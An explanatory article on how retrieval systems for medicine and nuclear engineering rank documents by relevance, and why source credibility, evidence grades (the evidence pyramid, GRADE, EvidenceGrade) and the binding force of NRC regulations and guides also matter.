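# Source credibility and authority in retrieval systems for healthcare and nuclear engineering

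## What search systems rank, and what relevance leaves out

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a language model answers from them. This gives the model knowledge it did not get in training, such as last month's guideline, a hospital's own protocols, or the procedures of one power plant. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call it the default way to adapt a model to outside knowledge in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. Developers have built RAG tools for physicians and for nuclear engineers, including the nuclear assistant NIVA.

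In both fields, a model can quote its source faithfully and still give a wrong answer because it used the wrong source. The search step usually ranks documents by how closely their text matches the question. A document can match closely even if it is unsound, not binding, out of date or meant for a different case.

### From documents to an answer

Before a RAG system can answer questions, software splits each document into passages called chunks. By default, OpenAI's hosted file-search tool for developers cuts text into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and repeats 400 tokens from one chunk to the next, so that a boundary is less likely to split an idea. A chunk from the middle of a guideline lacks the title page, date and issuer unless the developer stores them with it as metadata. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises doing this, and its pipeline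 keeps headings, timestamps and authorship with the text.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and compares the two by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom divides out the lengths of the vectors, so that only their direction counts. With lists of two numbers, a question at (1, 2) and a passage at (2, 4) point the same way and score 1, while a passage at (2, 1) scores 4/5, or 0.8. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same. The result is a relevance score, which measures how well a document's text matches a question, regardless of who wrote it.

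OpenAI illustrates the advantage of searching by meaning over plain word matching with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 0% on shared words and 65% on meaning, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on words and 28% on meaning. Word matching is still used, usually as BM25, a formula that scores the words a question and a passage share and gives rare words more weight. Tang and colleagues consider it often safer for identifiers and proper names, which would include drug codes and regulation numbers. Many systems run both searches and merge the results.

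The system keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, where k is a number the developer sets. A second model, called a reranker, often reorders these chunks before the language model reads them. A common type of reranker, the cross-encoder, scores the question and a passage together. According to *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026), this is more precise than comparing two vectors made separately. The score still measures only how well the passage fits the question.

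Finally, the system puts the remaining chunks into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer with citations. In newer "agentic" systems, the model also decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, but the retrieval stages are the same.

Citations let a reader trace a claim but don't guarantee that it is correct. In *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2027) tested Google's hosted RAG service on 200 questions about Chinese administrative documents. Seven of its answers were substantively wrong despite citing an average of 13 documents each. The service said that a district of Shenzhen pays certain doctoral graduates an allowance of 80,000 yuan, but the governing provision sets it at 200,000 yuan.

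### What precision at k counts

Developers often judge the retrieval step by precision at k, the share of the first k results that are relevant. If a physician asks how to dose an anticoagulant in a patient with kidney disease, and three of the first five passages address that question, precision at 5 is 0.6. The score doesn't depend on the order of those five passages or on whether the sixth is relevant.

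Suppose that two of the three on-topic passages come from a guideline its publisher has withdrawn. Precision at 5 is still 0.6 if the people who labelled the passages judged only whether each was on topic, but it drops to 0.2 if they judged whether a physician could rely on it. A system can therefore improve its precision on topic labels without becoming safer to use.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, labelled 120 health documents by topic, regardless of source type. They had written ten of the documents to mislead. Over ten questions, ranking by similarity alone reached a precision at 5 of 0.48, and the misleading documents took 32% of the top-five places. Ten questions are too few for a firm estimate, but the mechanism is clear, since a false article about vaccine safety can still match a question on that topic.

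### A close match to the wrong document

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) gives a medical example. Someone asks whether drinking water with meals dilutes the stomach's juices enough to affect digestion. In the search results, the Mayo Clinic says that water causes no problem, while several lifestyle bloggers say that it hinders digestion. All of the pages are on topic, and a blog post written around that exact question may match it best.

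Yao and colleagues tested how much this matters with 120 yes/no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs. For each question they collected ten web pages from a mix of prominent and obscure sites, and had five small open models answer. Keeping only the pages a model judged most relevant made four of the five models less accurate than keeping all ten. Qwen3-14B fell from 58% correct to between 45% and 52%, depending on how many pages it kept. The paper's text describes improvement under every filter, but its results contradict this. Selecting pages only by how authoritative their web address appeared raised accuracy for all five models. Because the test deliberately mixed good and bad sites, the size of the effect may not carry over to a collection with fewer bad ones.

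A search system might be asked what criteria a reactor's emergency cooling must meet after a loss-of-coolant accident, in which the water that cools the fuel escapes. In the United States, the answer is in section 50.46 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) uses the same vocabulary, but it concerns a petition that the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), denied. The petitioner wanted the NRC to replace its limits on the temperature and oxidation of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, with a rule capping ruptured fuel rods at 1 percent after a small pipe break and 10 percent after a large one. A chunk of that notice could match the question almost perfectly and supply these two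 rejected percentages instead of the actual requirements.

NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements And Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria* is a draft, which would be even harder to catch. It is headed "Final rule" but has a note at the front that staff are still discussing one point. A chunk from its middle would contain neither the heading nor the note.

Some retrieval models do not even reliably detect whether a passage contains the answer. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents that differed in one controlled feature and compared how retrievers scored them over 250 questions. Scores rose when a document was short, put the key sentence first, repeated the name used in the question or spelled it the same way. When the researchers combined these features in documents without the answer, even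 the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. For a question about who publishes the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the favoured text repeats the title three times and never names the publisher. The retrievers in the study are now old.

Newer search systems still have difficulty with similar documents. In *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for collections of near-duplicate texts, recall in the top ten results fell steadily as the documents became more similar, and legal texts were the most similar of any domain. Successive editions of a regulation or guideline resemble each other in the same way.

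### Five properties outside the score

Before relying on a document, a careful physician or engineer would check at least five things that a relevance score does not contain.

| Property | What it concerns | Medical example | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential authority | The claim a source has on belief because of how its findings were produced | A randomised trial against a single case report | A series of fuel tests against a rough estimate |
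| Formal authority | The binding force a document has because of who issued it and under what power | A hospital's mandatory protocol against an editorial | A regulation against a petition to change it |
| Currency | Whether the document is still the latest valid version | A guideline against the edition it replaced | A procedure against its previous revision |
| Applicability | Whether it covers the patient, plant, jurisdiction and date in question | Adult dosing advice when the patient is a child | A light-water reactor rule when the reactor is gas-cooled |
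| Exactness | Whether it contains the precise value, unit or term that the question needs | A dose per day when the question is about dose per kilogram | A large-break limit when the question is about a small break |

These properties vary independently, so a system cannot use one as a stand-in for the rest. On July 1, 2026, the NRC issued a 553-page proposal to rewrite much of reactor licensing, as Power Magazine reported. That day, the proposal was the newest official text on the subject, but it was not binding. The government updates the eCFR continuously, but it is not an official legal edition of the regulations.

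Better text matching will not supply most of this information, because much of it is not in the passage. Wang and colleagues point out that two documents can be nearly identical in wording even though one is no longer in force or applies only to a neighbouring city. A document's replacement usually appears later, so the old text cannot show that it has been replaced.

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, had five experts review AI answers about the European Union for an Icelandic public service. When an answer drew on web search, neither its fluency nor its fit to the question indicated whether its sources were trustworthy.

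### Credibility is not truth

Communication researchers use the term "credibility" when they study judgements about sources. Rieh and Danielson's *Credibility* describes it as a perceived quality of a source. Choi and Stvilia (2015), in *Web Credibility Assessment*, report broad agreement that credibility rests on the receiver's perception and not on the object itself. The same leaflet can therefore be credible to a nurse but not to a pharmacist. The two main components of credibility are trustworthiness, meaning perceived honesty and fairness, and expertise, meaning perceived knowledge and skill.

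Whether a claim is true does not depend on who believes it, but people can seldom check a claim for themselves, so they judge it by its source. A retrieval system that ranks credible sources first should put true claims first more often, provided its signs of credibility are good. It will still sometimes rank a false statement above a true one, because a respected clinic can publish an error about something an anonymous blogger gets right.

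Software also needs something it can measure. Yao and colleagues treat authority as more objective than credibility, because a publisher has it before anyone reads a particular document. They measure it by PageRank, which scores a website by the links it receives from other important sites. They concede that PageRank misjudges some sources, such as official sites with few incoming links, which score low, and respected specialist blogs, which can rank below news aggregators. Their models often estimated authority better from a site's name alone than from the name plus a sample of its text. When the largest model scored lists of ten sites, adding the text lowered its correlation with PageRank from 0.74 to 0.63. The text did help with pairs of sites of nearly equal rank.

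### Persuasive evidence and binding rules

Links and reputation reveal little about the most important difference between the two fields. In medicine, a guideline carries weight mainly because of the studies behind it. A physician may depart from it when it suits a patient poorly or a better trial contradicts it, but should be able to explain why.

A nuclear regulation applies regardless of the state of the research. The NRC describes its rules in Title 10 as "binding on all persons and organizations who receive a license". A convincing study might support counting ruptured rods instead of limiting cladding temperature, and an engineer could cite it when asking for a change in the rule. The plant must still meet the limits in section 50.46 until the NRC amends the rule or grants an exemption.

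Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction between general knowledge, which observation and reasoning can confirm, and normative knowledge, which is correct only by reference to the document that lays it down. Both professions use both kinds. A hospital protocol can bind its staff, and nuclear safety analysis depends on experimental data of varying quality. But healthcare relies more on general knowledge and nuclear engineering more on normative knowledge, so they need different rankings. Ranking a strong new trial above an older guideline may well help a physician, while ranking a strong new study above the regulation in force could mislead an engineer about what the law requires.

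### Where a judgement about sources can enter

People can build such judgements into a RAG system at six points. The first is the choice of collection. A curated collection, whose documents people have chosen in advance, keeps out many bad sources but can go out of date, which was the only reason reviewers in the Icelandic study flagged curated sources. The second is labelling. A person or program has to record each document's issuer, date, type and scope, and any mistakes carry into every later step. Wang and colleagues use a model to extract these details and have people review them.

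Once documents are labeled, a developer can apply a hard filter, a rule that excludes a document whatever its relevance score. OpenAI's retrieval service, for example, can restrict a search by region or date before it compares any text. A developer can instead use a soft weight, a quality signal that shifts a document's rank but can be outweighed by other signals. One common kind is the source prior, a weight assigned in advance based on the document's source type or grade. A repealed rule can still rank high despite a soft weight if its text matches the query closely enough. A hard filter can exclude the document that answers the question if one label is wrong.

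Source credibility can also affect how a language model uses the retrieved text, though not consistently. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and places, attributed to invented sources. The models generally favored government bodies, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

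The physician or engineer who asked the question can still open the cited document and check its issuer, date and scope. In the system that Wang and colleagues built, every answer begins with an instruction to do so.

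## How medicine grades evidence and how a system assigns the grades

To rank medical documents by evidential authority, a retrieval system needs to know how researchers produced the findings in each one. Two methods of grading evidence are common in medicine. The evidence pyramid ranks single studies by their design, while GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates all the evidence on one outcome together. Software can now place a study in the pyramid fairly well, but there is much less evidence that it can produce a sound GRADE rating.

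### The evidence pyramid

The pyramid orders study designs by how well they protect against error. Versions differ in detail. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R3*, a method for training models to search medical literature, use these six levels:

| Level | Design | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review or meta-analysis | Researchers find all studies of a question by a stated method and often pool the results | It is only as good as the studies it includes |
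| 2 | Randomised controlled trial | Chance decides who gets which treatment | It may be small, short or unlike ordinary practice |
| 3 | Cohort study | Researchers follow people who did and did not have a treatment or exposure | The groups may differ in other ways |
| 4 | Case-control study | Researchers compare the pasts of people with and without a disease | People may misremember, and the comparison group may be a poor match |
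| 5 | Case series or case report | Physicians describe one or more patients | It has no comparison group |
| 6 | Expert opinion | Experts draw on experience and background knowledge | Experts may favour what they already believe |

Randomised trials rank high because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. In a cohort study, researchers can adjust only for differences they know about.

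Hormone therapy after the menopause is the standard example of why this matters. In the 1980s and 1990s, observational studies found that women who took hormones had roughly 35% to 50% less coronary heart disease, and many physicians prescribed hormones partly for that reason. The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. Its investigators stopped this part of the trial in 2002, after about five years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. Women on hormones had 29% more coronary events than women on placebo. They also had more strokes and breast cancers, but fewer hip fractures.

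One explanation for the gap between the cohort studies and the trial is that women who chose hormones were already healthier and wealthier than those who did not. Later reanalyses attributed much of the gap to when women started hormones. Women in the cohort studies had mostly started around the menopause, whereas those in the trial were 63 on average. The trial was less prone to bias, but it studied a somewhat different group of women.

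Study design alone is not enough to grade evidence, however. No trial has randomly assigned people to decades of smoking, so the case that smoking causes lung cancer rests on cohort and case-control studies. In Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's study of British doctors, the annual death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 among non-smokers and 2.27 per 1,000 among those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. A 32-fold gap is hard to explain by any other difference between smokers and non-smokers. A hard filter that admitted only randomised trials and reviews of them would exclude this study.

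### How GRADE adjusts for more than design

GRADE takes design as a starting point and then adjusts for other strengths and weaknesses. More than 100 organisations endorse it, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. Reviewers first fix the question: which patients, which alternatives and which outcomes. For each outcome they then rate their certainty in the whole body of evidence:

- **High:** they are confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate.
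- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close to the estimate.
- **Low:** the true effect might be markedly different.
- **Very low:** the true effect is probably markedly different.

Evidence starts with a rating of high if it comes from randomised trials and low if it comes from observational studies. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons, usually by one or two levels each. The table below applies these reasons to whether combined hormone therapy prevents coronary disease, with the Women's Health Initiative as the main evidence. It gives one defensible set of judgements for two groups of women.

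| Reason to rate down | What reviewers look for | Women in their sixties | Women just past the menopause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies | No change: many women stopped their pills, but those who classified the heart attacks did not know who was on hormones | No change |
| Inconsistency | Unexplained disagreement between studies | No change: an earlier trial in women with heart disease also found no overall benefit | No change |
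| Indirectness | Patients, treatments or outcomes unlike those in the question | No change | Down one level: most participants were over ten years past the menopause |
| Imprecision | Too little data for a firm estimate | No change: the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 63% more coronary events, which leaves no room for a benefit | Down one level: this group had few coronary events |
| Publication bias | Signs that unwelcome results stayed unpublished | No change | No change |
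| **Certainty** | | **High** | **Low** |

Reviewers can also raise a rating, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it. As a rule of thumb, a doubling of risk can raise the rating by one level and a fivefold increase by two. The evidence on smoking starts at low and reaches high on the size of the effect alone, and the steady rise in risk with the number of cigarettes supports that rating further. The cohort studies of hormones found at most a halving of risk, which is not enough to count as a large effect, so their evidence would have stayed at low.

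Certainty of evidence describes how well researchers know an effect, while strength of recommendation also depends on how the benefits compare with the harms, costs and what patients want. Trials leave little doubt that hormones relieve hot flushes, but whether a particular woman should take them depends on her other risks and how much the flushes bother her, so a guideline panel might reasonably make only a weak recommendation. A panel may also strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if the treatment could save a life at little risk. An index that stores strength of recommendation as certainty of evidence will underrate the evidence in the first case and overrate it in the second.

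These judgements leave room for disagreement. BMJ Best Practice warns that reviewers cannot apply GRADE mechanically.

### One paper, several grades

GRADE rates evidence by outcome rather than by document, which is the main difficulty for a retrieval system. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* requires a separate rating for each important outcome, and GRADE evidence tables should be based on systematic reviews. A search index usually stores one label for each document or chunk.

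No single rating would be right for every finding in the trial report above. The report supports a high rating for one group of women and a low rating for another. A reviewer could also lower the rating for its hip fracture finding to moderate for imprecision, because the trial recorded 34% fewer hip fractures in the hormone group, but the confidence interval ran from 55% fewer to only 2% fewer.

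An index can still store some of what a GRADE rating needs. A study's design and sample size are fixed once it is published. Its risk of bias is nearly fixed, although it can vary by outcome, since knowing who got the treatment can distort a pain score more easily than a count of deaths. Indirectness depends on the question, inconsistency and publication bias depend on what other studies found, and imprecision depends on all the data available for the outcome. A developer can therefore label each document with an evidence level in advance, but the system has to judge the rest after the question arrives. Most automatic labelling assigns only the evidence level.

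### Labels from metadata and classifiers

People can assign the labels. At Harvard Medical School's Library of Evidence, two curators and a clinician each grade a recommendation and must agree before the library publishes it, according to the library's *About* page. That works for a small curated collection, but not for the tens of millions of papers in a medical database.

The easiest way to grade evidence automatically is to use labels that already exist. PubMed, the US government's index of medical literature, records a publication type for each paper, such as "Clinical Trial" or "Review". Frihat and Fuhr (2025) point out in *Supporting Evidence-Based Medicine by Finding Both Relevant and Significant Works* that these types do not rank evidence. A "Review", for example, may be a rigorous systematic review or one expert's summary of a field.

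Frihat and Fuhr trained a classifier to assign evidence levels to papers. They collected 2,816 papers with evidence levels stated in German cancer guidelines, and used them to fine-tune three versions of PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on PubMed abstracts. The three models vote to assign each paper one of seven levels. In this scheme, a systematic review's rank depends on the studies it covers, so a review of case-control studies ranks below a single cohort study. The six-level scheme in *Med-R3* would put the same review at the top. A label is therefore hard to interpret unless the index also records which scheme it came from.

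On papers held back for testing, the vote reached a macro F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.59 for a simpler word-based classifier. F1 combines how often an assigned label is right with the share of papers at that level the classifier finds, and "macro" means that each level counts equally, however many papers it has. Mistakes tended to confuse neighbouring levels, which does less harm than confusing a case series with a review of trials.

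Frihat and Fuhr then labelled more than 26 million abstracts. Only 14% fell in the top two levels (randomised trials and systematic reviews of them), while 41% fell in the lowest. Some of those papers do not belong in the pyramid, but the classifier had to choose a level for every abstract, including work in fields such as bioinformatics where the levels have no meaning.

To see whether the labels helped searches, they used the TREC Precision Medicine collections from 2017 to 2019. These contain questions about a disease and a gene, with experts' judgements of which abstracts are relevant. The main measure was NDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten. It starts from a sum over the ranks:

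DCG = Σ rⱼ / max(1, log₂ j)

Here rⱼ is the relevance grade, from 0 to 2, of the document at rank j. NDCG is this sum, called DCG, divided by the highest value any ordering could achieve. If only two documents are relevant, with grades 2 and 1, and a system puts them first and third, DCG is 2 + 1/1.58, or about 2.63. The highest possible value is 3, so NDCG is about 0.88.

Searching only the top two evidence levels raised NDCG@10 from 0.46 to 0.54 on the 2017 questions, from 0.59 to 0.69 on the 2018 questions, and from 0.54 to 0.65 on the 2019 questions. The experts had judged relevance without regard to evidence level, so the gain means that trials and their reviews were more often on topic, not that the answers became more reliable. Precision at 10 rose by only 0.03 or 0.04. The filter removed 86% of the collection, and Frihat and Fuhr suggest searching the lower levels when the top ones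 have no answer, as with treatments too new for large trials.

They also acknowledge that their labels describe a study's design and not how well researchers carried it out. A trial that lost half its participants gets the same label as one that kept them all.

### Labels from language models

A general language model can assign evidence levels without special training. Lu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 a short instruction listing the six levels, followed by a document's text, and had it return only the name of a level. The instruction did not include the user's question, so the label could not reflect how well the study fitted that question.

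They used the labels to train other models to search better. A model earned more reward when its searches brought back documents from higher levels:

R = (1/D) Σ (7 − eⱼ)

D is the number of documents retrieved and eⱼ is the level of document j. A systematic review gets 6 points, a trial 5 and an expert's opinion 1, so a search that returned one of each would score 4. When the researchers removed this reward, the average benchmark score of one model built on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 56.0% to 54.2%.

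Lu and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3's labels for 150 documents with labels that two clinical researchers had agreed on. The weighted kappa was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones. When the model assigned one of the top two levels, it was right more than 89% of the time. That is good enough to use the labels as one factor in ranking documents, but risky if the labels alone decide which documents are excluded.

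The collection is also hard to grade because it mixed 600,000 papers with 470,000 Wikipedia entries, 10,000 books and 10,000 clinical guidelines. A guideline does not fit naturally into any of the six levels, because it may summarise dozens of trials or record the views of a committee. The researchers also split long texts into chunks, and a chunk from a trial's discussion section may not mention that the study was randomised. A developer should therefore store the whole document's evidence level with each chunk, along with the document's date and issuer.

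Training with these labels did not ensure that a model relied on the best evidence. Two physicians examined 300 wrong answers from a larger trained model and attributed 14% of them to the model ignoring high-quality evidence. When asked which diabetes drug was most likely to cause low blood sugar, the model cited a 2020 observational study of rosiglitazone instead of a large 2023 randomised trial that pointed to glimepiride.

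Some newer systems read whole papers and rate more than study design. *Brain AI Scientist* (Zhao, Gu and Fang, 2026) describes a system that connects a psychiatric patient's brain scan with published research. It converts each selected paper to text and divides it among several language-model agents, which extract the methods, participants and results. Another agent rates the paper's quality, including its design, sample size, blinding and risk of bias. A separate calculation estimates how closely the participants resemble the patient, for example in age and IQ. Keeping the two ratings separate is sensible because only the paper's relevance depends on the patient.

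The quality score has problems. Zhao and colleagues write that journal-level measures serve only as context, but their published scores include up to 0.3 points for the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite it. A study can earn no more than that for its sample size. The top-ranked of 27 studies scored 2.702, and only its journal put it ahead of five studies that scored 2.700, all of which had scored higher for sample size. The system also gives up to 0.1 points for the share of a study's results that are statistically significant, whereas GRADE reviewers worry that studies without significant results may never be published. The evaluation scored complete reports on 17 people with autism but did not compare the quality ratings with those of human reviewers.

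### Can models judge the quality of evidence?

Judging how far to trust evidence is harder than assigning a design label. Wang and Chen (2025) tested language models on this judgment in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*. They had GPT-4o turn each of 8,533 abstracts from Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, into a question with an answer and a label for the quality of the evidence (high, moderate, low, very low or missing). They then put the questions to two other models without showing them the abstracts.

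| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the question | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| Saying whether trials and observational studies disagreed | 57.0% | 59.1% |
| Rating the quality of the evidence | 32.1% | 38.8% |

Both models did poorly at rating quality. GPT-5 also seldom detected disagreements between trials and observational studies, such as the one over hormone therapy, with an F1 score of 0.13.

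These results show that models judge the quality of evidence poorly from memory. A retrieval system would instead give the model the paper to grade, and these results don't measure how well it could do that. A model generated the answer key, and when Wang and Chen checked 100 of the questions and answers by hand, 86 fully matched the source. Both tested models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

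The models answered more accurately when the underlying review was highly cited. GPT-5 was right 59.1% of the time for the least-cited reviews and 79.1% for the most-cited. GPT-4o-mini was right about half the time when a review had under 10 citations, and almost 80% of the time when it had over 100. The age of the reviews did not explain the pattern. This result concerns the answers, not the quality ratings, but it suggests that models learn well-known research better than obscure research, regardless of rigor. Retrieval can compensate for this, as GPT-4o-mini answered 91.6% of the questions correctly when given the correct abstract.

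The researchers also used 2,581 recommendations from the American Heart Association, which grades the strength of each recommendation separately from the quality of its evidence. GPT-4o-mini rated the evidence from 1 to 5. It gave an average of just over 4 to recommendations backed by several randomised trials or a meta-analysis, and between 3.6 and 3.8 to those based on limited data or expert opinion. The order was right, but the gap was only about half a point, so a system that used these scores directly would treat expert opinion as almost equal to the best trials.

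Software has been used for longer to assess risk of bias, which is only one of GRADE's five reasons to rate evidence down. RobotReviewer, which dates from 2014, reads reports of randomised trials, rates their risk of bias and extracts text to support each rating. Frihat and Fuhr cite several evaluations that found it about as good as human reviewers. RobotReviewer does not cover most other kinds of study.

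Human ratings are an imperfect standard. The GRADE Working Group (2026) discusses a review team that found Cochrane's current risk-of-bias tool useful but difficult and slow to apply. The group adds that readers need to know both the rating and how reviewers reached it. An automatic grade should therefore come with its reasons, so that a physician can check them.

The working group is also developing its own software, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group will use it to rate the certainty of evidence about treatment effects.

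### EvidenceGrade

In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) launched EvidenceGrade, a feature of its medical search engine that automatically grades the published evidence cited in an answer. More than 690,000 US physicians were using the search engine that month, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*.

OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, explained the process to Fierce Healthcare. The system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. Finally, it weighs the strength of the study designs, the consistency and precision of the results, and how directly they apply to the question. This produces one of five letters:

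- **A:** the best achievable designs for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-conducted prospective cohorts, or current evidence-based guidelines with strong recommendations.
- **B:** suitable designs with notable limitations, such as small samples or observational evidence on a question about treatment.
- **C:** weaker sources, such as narrative reviews and expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations.
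- **D:** case reports, case series, laboratory data or reasoning from biological mechanisms.
- **U:** the system cannot assign a grade.

EvidenceGrade avoids the main weakness of a fixed label by assigning a grade after the question is asked. The same trial can contribute to an A in one answer and a C in another. The company says the method builds on GRADE, but it differs from a formal GRADE review in several ways. A formal review starts with a systematic search for all relevant studies, whereas EvidenceGrade considers only those the search engine retrieved. If the engine misses a trial with an opposite result, the grade cannot reflect the disagreement.

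A formal review also rates each outcome separately, while EvidenceGrade gives the whole answer one letter. An answer about hormone therapy might cover hot flushes, fractures, breast cancer and heart disease, and the certainty differs among them. A guideline's strong recommendation can also count towards an A, although GRADE separates the strength of a recommendation from the certainty of the evidence. EvidenceGrade's definitions are also more lenient towards observational studies. Before 2002, the cohort studies that linked hormones to less heart disease could have earned a B (moderate evidence), whereas GRADE would have started them at low.

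The letters could also cause confusion outside OpenEvidence. Mount Sinai's *Evidence Grades*, a library guide, notes that grading schemes are not standardised. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention, also uses A to D. It gives a D when it recommends against a service because it has at least moderate certainty that the service has no net benefit, whereas a D from EvidenceGrade means there is hardly any evidence.

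OpenEvidence describes the feature as a starting point for improvement and as a complement to formal reviews, which exist for only a fraction of the questions physicians face. Its launch announcement contains no figures on how often the grades match those of trained reviewers, or on whether seeing the grades improves physicians' decisions.

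## How nuclear documents rank, and which ones bind

Labeling a nuclear document's formal authority is easier than grading a medical study, because a developer can usually start with the issuer and document type on the first page. However, that page seldom shows whether a particular plant has to follow the document. Much of the NRC's guidance is optional, but a plant's owner can make it part of that plant's obligations.

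### The order of documents in the United States

The table lists documents roughly from most to least binding. A licensee is an organisation that holds an NRC licence, such as the company that runs a power plant.

| Document | Whom it binds | Where its force comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes, mainly the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | The NRC and everyone it regulates | Congress passes them |
| Regulations in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR) | Every licensee or applicant that the rule covers | The NRC issues them under the statutes |
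| Orders | The licensees they name | The NRC issues them to require an action or change a licence |
| Licence conditions and technical specifications | One plant | The NRC makes them part of the plant's licence |
| Final safety analysis report | One plant, within limits | Regulations require the licensee to keep it up to date and restrict changes to what it describes |
| Written commitments | One plant, though usually not as law | The licensee promises the NRC in writing to do something |
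| Regulatory guides | Nobody by default | A regulation or a plant can adopt them |
| NUREG reports | Nobody by default | A plant can adopt a method from one |
| Industry guidance | Nobody by default, though members of an industry body may have agreed to follow its standards | The NRC can endorse it, and a plant can adopt it |
| Operating experience, such as reports of equipment failures | Nobody | It can lead the NRC to issue an order or change a rule |

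Technical specifications are the operating limits in a plant's licence. They state, for example, which emergency pumps must be available and how long the reactor may run without one. To change them, the licensee must ask the NRC to amend the licence.

The safety analysis report describes the plant and how it would respond to accidents. The licensee can change some of what the report describes without the regulator's prior approval, but section 50.59 of the regulations requires a licence amendment if a change would, for example, cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident.

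Regulatory guides describe methods that NRC staff accept for meeting a rule. Licensees do not have to follow them, and NRC's *Guidance Regarding Radiation Protection for New Reactors* states that they "are not substitutes for regulations". Still, the NRC says that following a guide simplifies approval, because its staff have already judged the method acceptable. A retrieval system would be wrong to present a guide's method as a legal requirement, but leaving the guide out may lead to a slower review for the engineer.

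"NUREG" is a publication series, not a level of authority. It includes research results, accounts of regulatory decisions, investigations of incidents, and the Standard Review Plan, which NRC staff use to review applications for power reactors. The label "NUREG" alone is therefore little guide to a document's purpose.

### How a lower document gains force

The NRC can make an outside standard binding by incorporating it by reference, which means naming a particular edition in a regulation. Section 50.55a does this for parts of the boiler and pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The binding edition is often an older one. In December 2025, the NRC (2025) proposed to incorporate the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, an electrical engineering standard for reactor safety systems, while the regulation still named the 1991 edition.

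NRC's *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers' Code Cases* (2014) incorporated three of the agency's own regulatory guides into its regulations. These guides list code cases, which are ASME's alternatives to particular provisions of its code. Licensees don't have to use a listed case, but those that do must meet any conditions the NRC has attached. An index that labels every regulatory guide "not binding" would mislead an engineer who had chosen one of these cases.

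Endorsement is weaker. The NRC can state in a regulatory guide that an industry document offers an acceptable way to meet a rule, sometimes with exceptions, but a licensee can still use another method. One such document is NEI 96-07, in which the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, explains how to apply section 50.59. A developer should link an endorsed document to its endorsement, because an engineer who reads only the industry text will not see the NRC's exceptions.

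A plant can also become bound by a document through its licensing basis, the requirements and commitments under which it is allowed to operate. The licensing basis includes the rules and orders that apply to the plant, its licence and technical specifications, the design information in its safety analysis report, and the written commitments still in effect. If the safety analysis report states that the plant follows revision 1 of a guide, its engineers need to work to revision 1 until the licensee properly changes that commitment.

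When the NRC revises a guide, it does not require plants whose licensing basis includes the old version to adopt the new one. Current licensees can also keep using a guide the NRC has withdrawn, although nobody should use it for new licensing work. Two similar plants can therefore correctly follow different revisions of the same guide, and a filter that keeps only the latest revision would remove the right document for one of them.

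Some parts of a licensing basis are hard to find because they are in correspondence. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, report that the review of NuScale's reactor design alone involved 4,000 requests for additional information. They propose that applicants' and regulators' software agents exchange messages with a declared type and a record of who has authority to send them. This would record a document's status at filing, so a search system would not have to infer it years later.

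### "Shall" and "should"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sorts its safety standards into three tiers:

- **Safety Fundamentals** set out ten broad principles, such as that the operator must have prime responsibility for safety.
- **Safety Requirements** use "shall" for what is necessary to satisfy those principles.
- **Safety Guides** use "should" to recommend ways of meeting the requirements, and accept equivalent alternatives.

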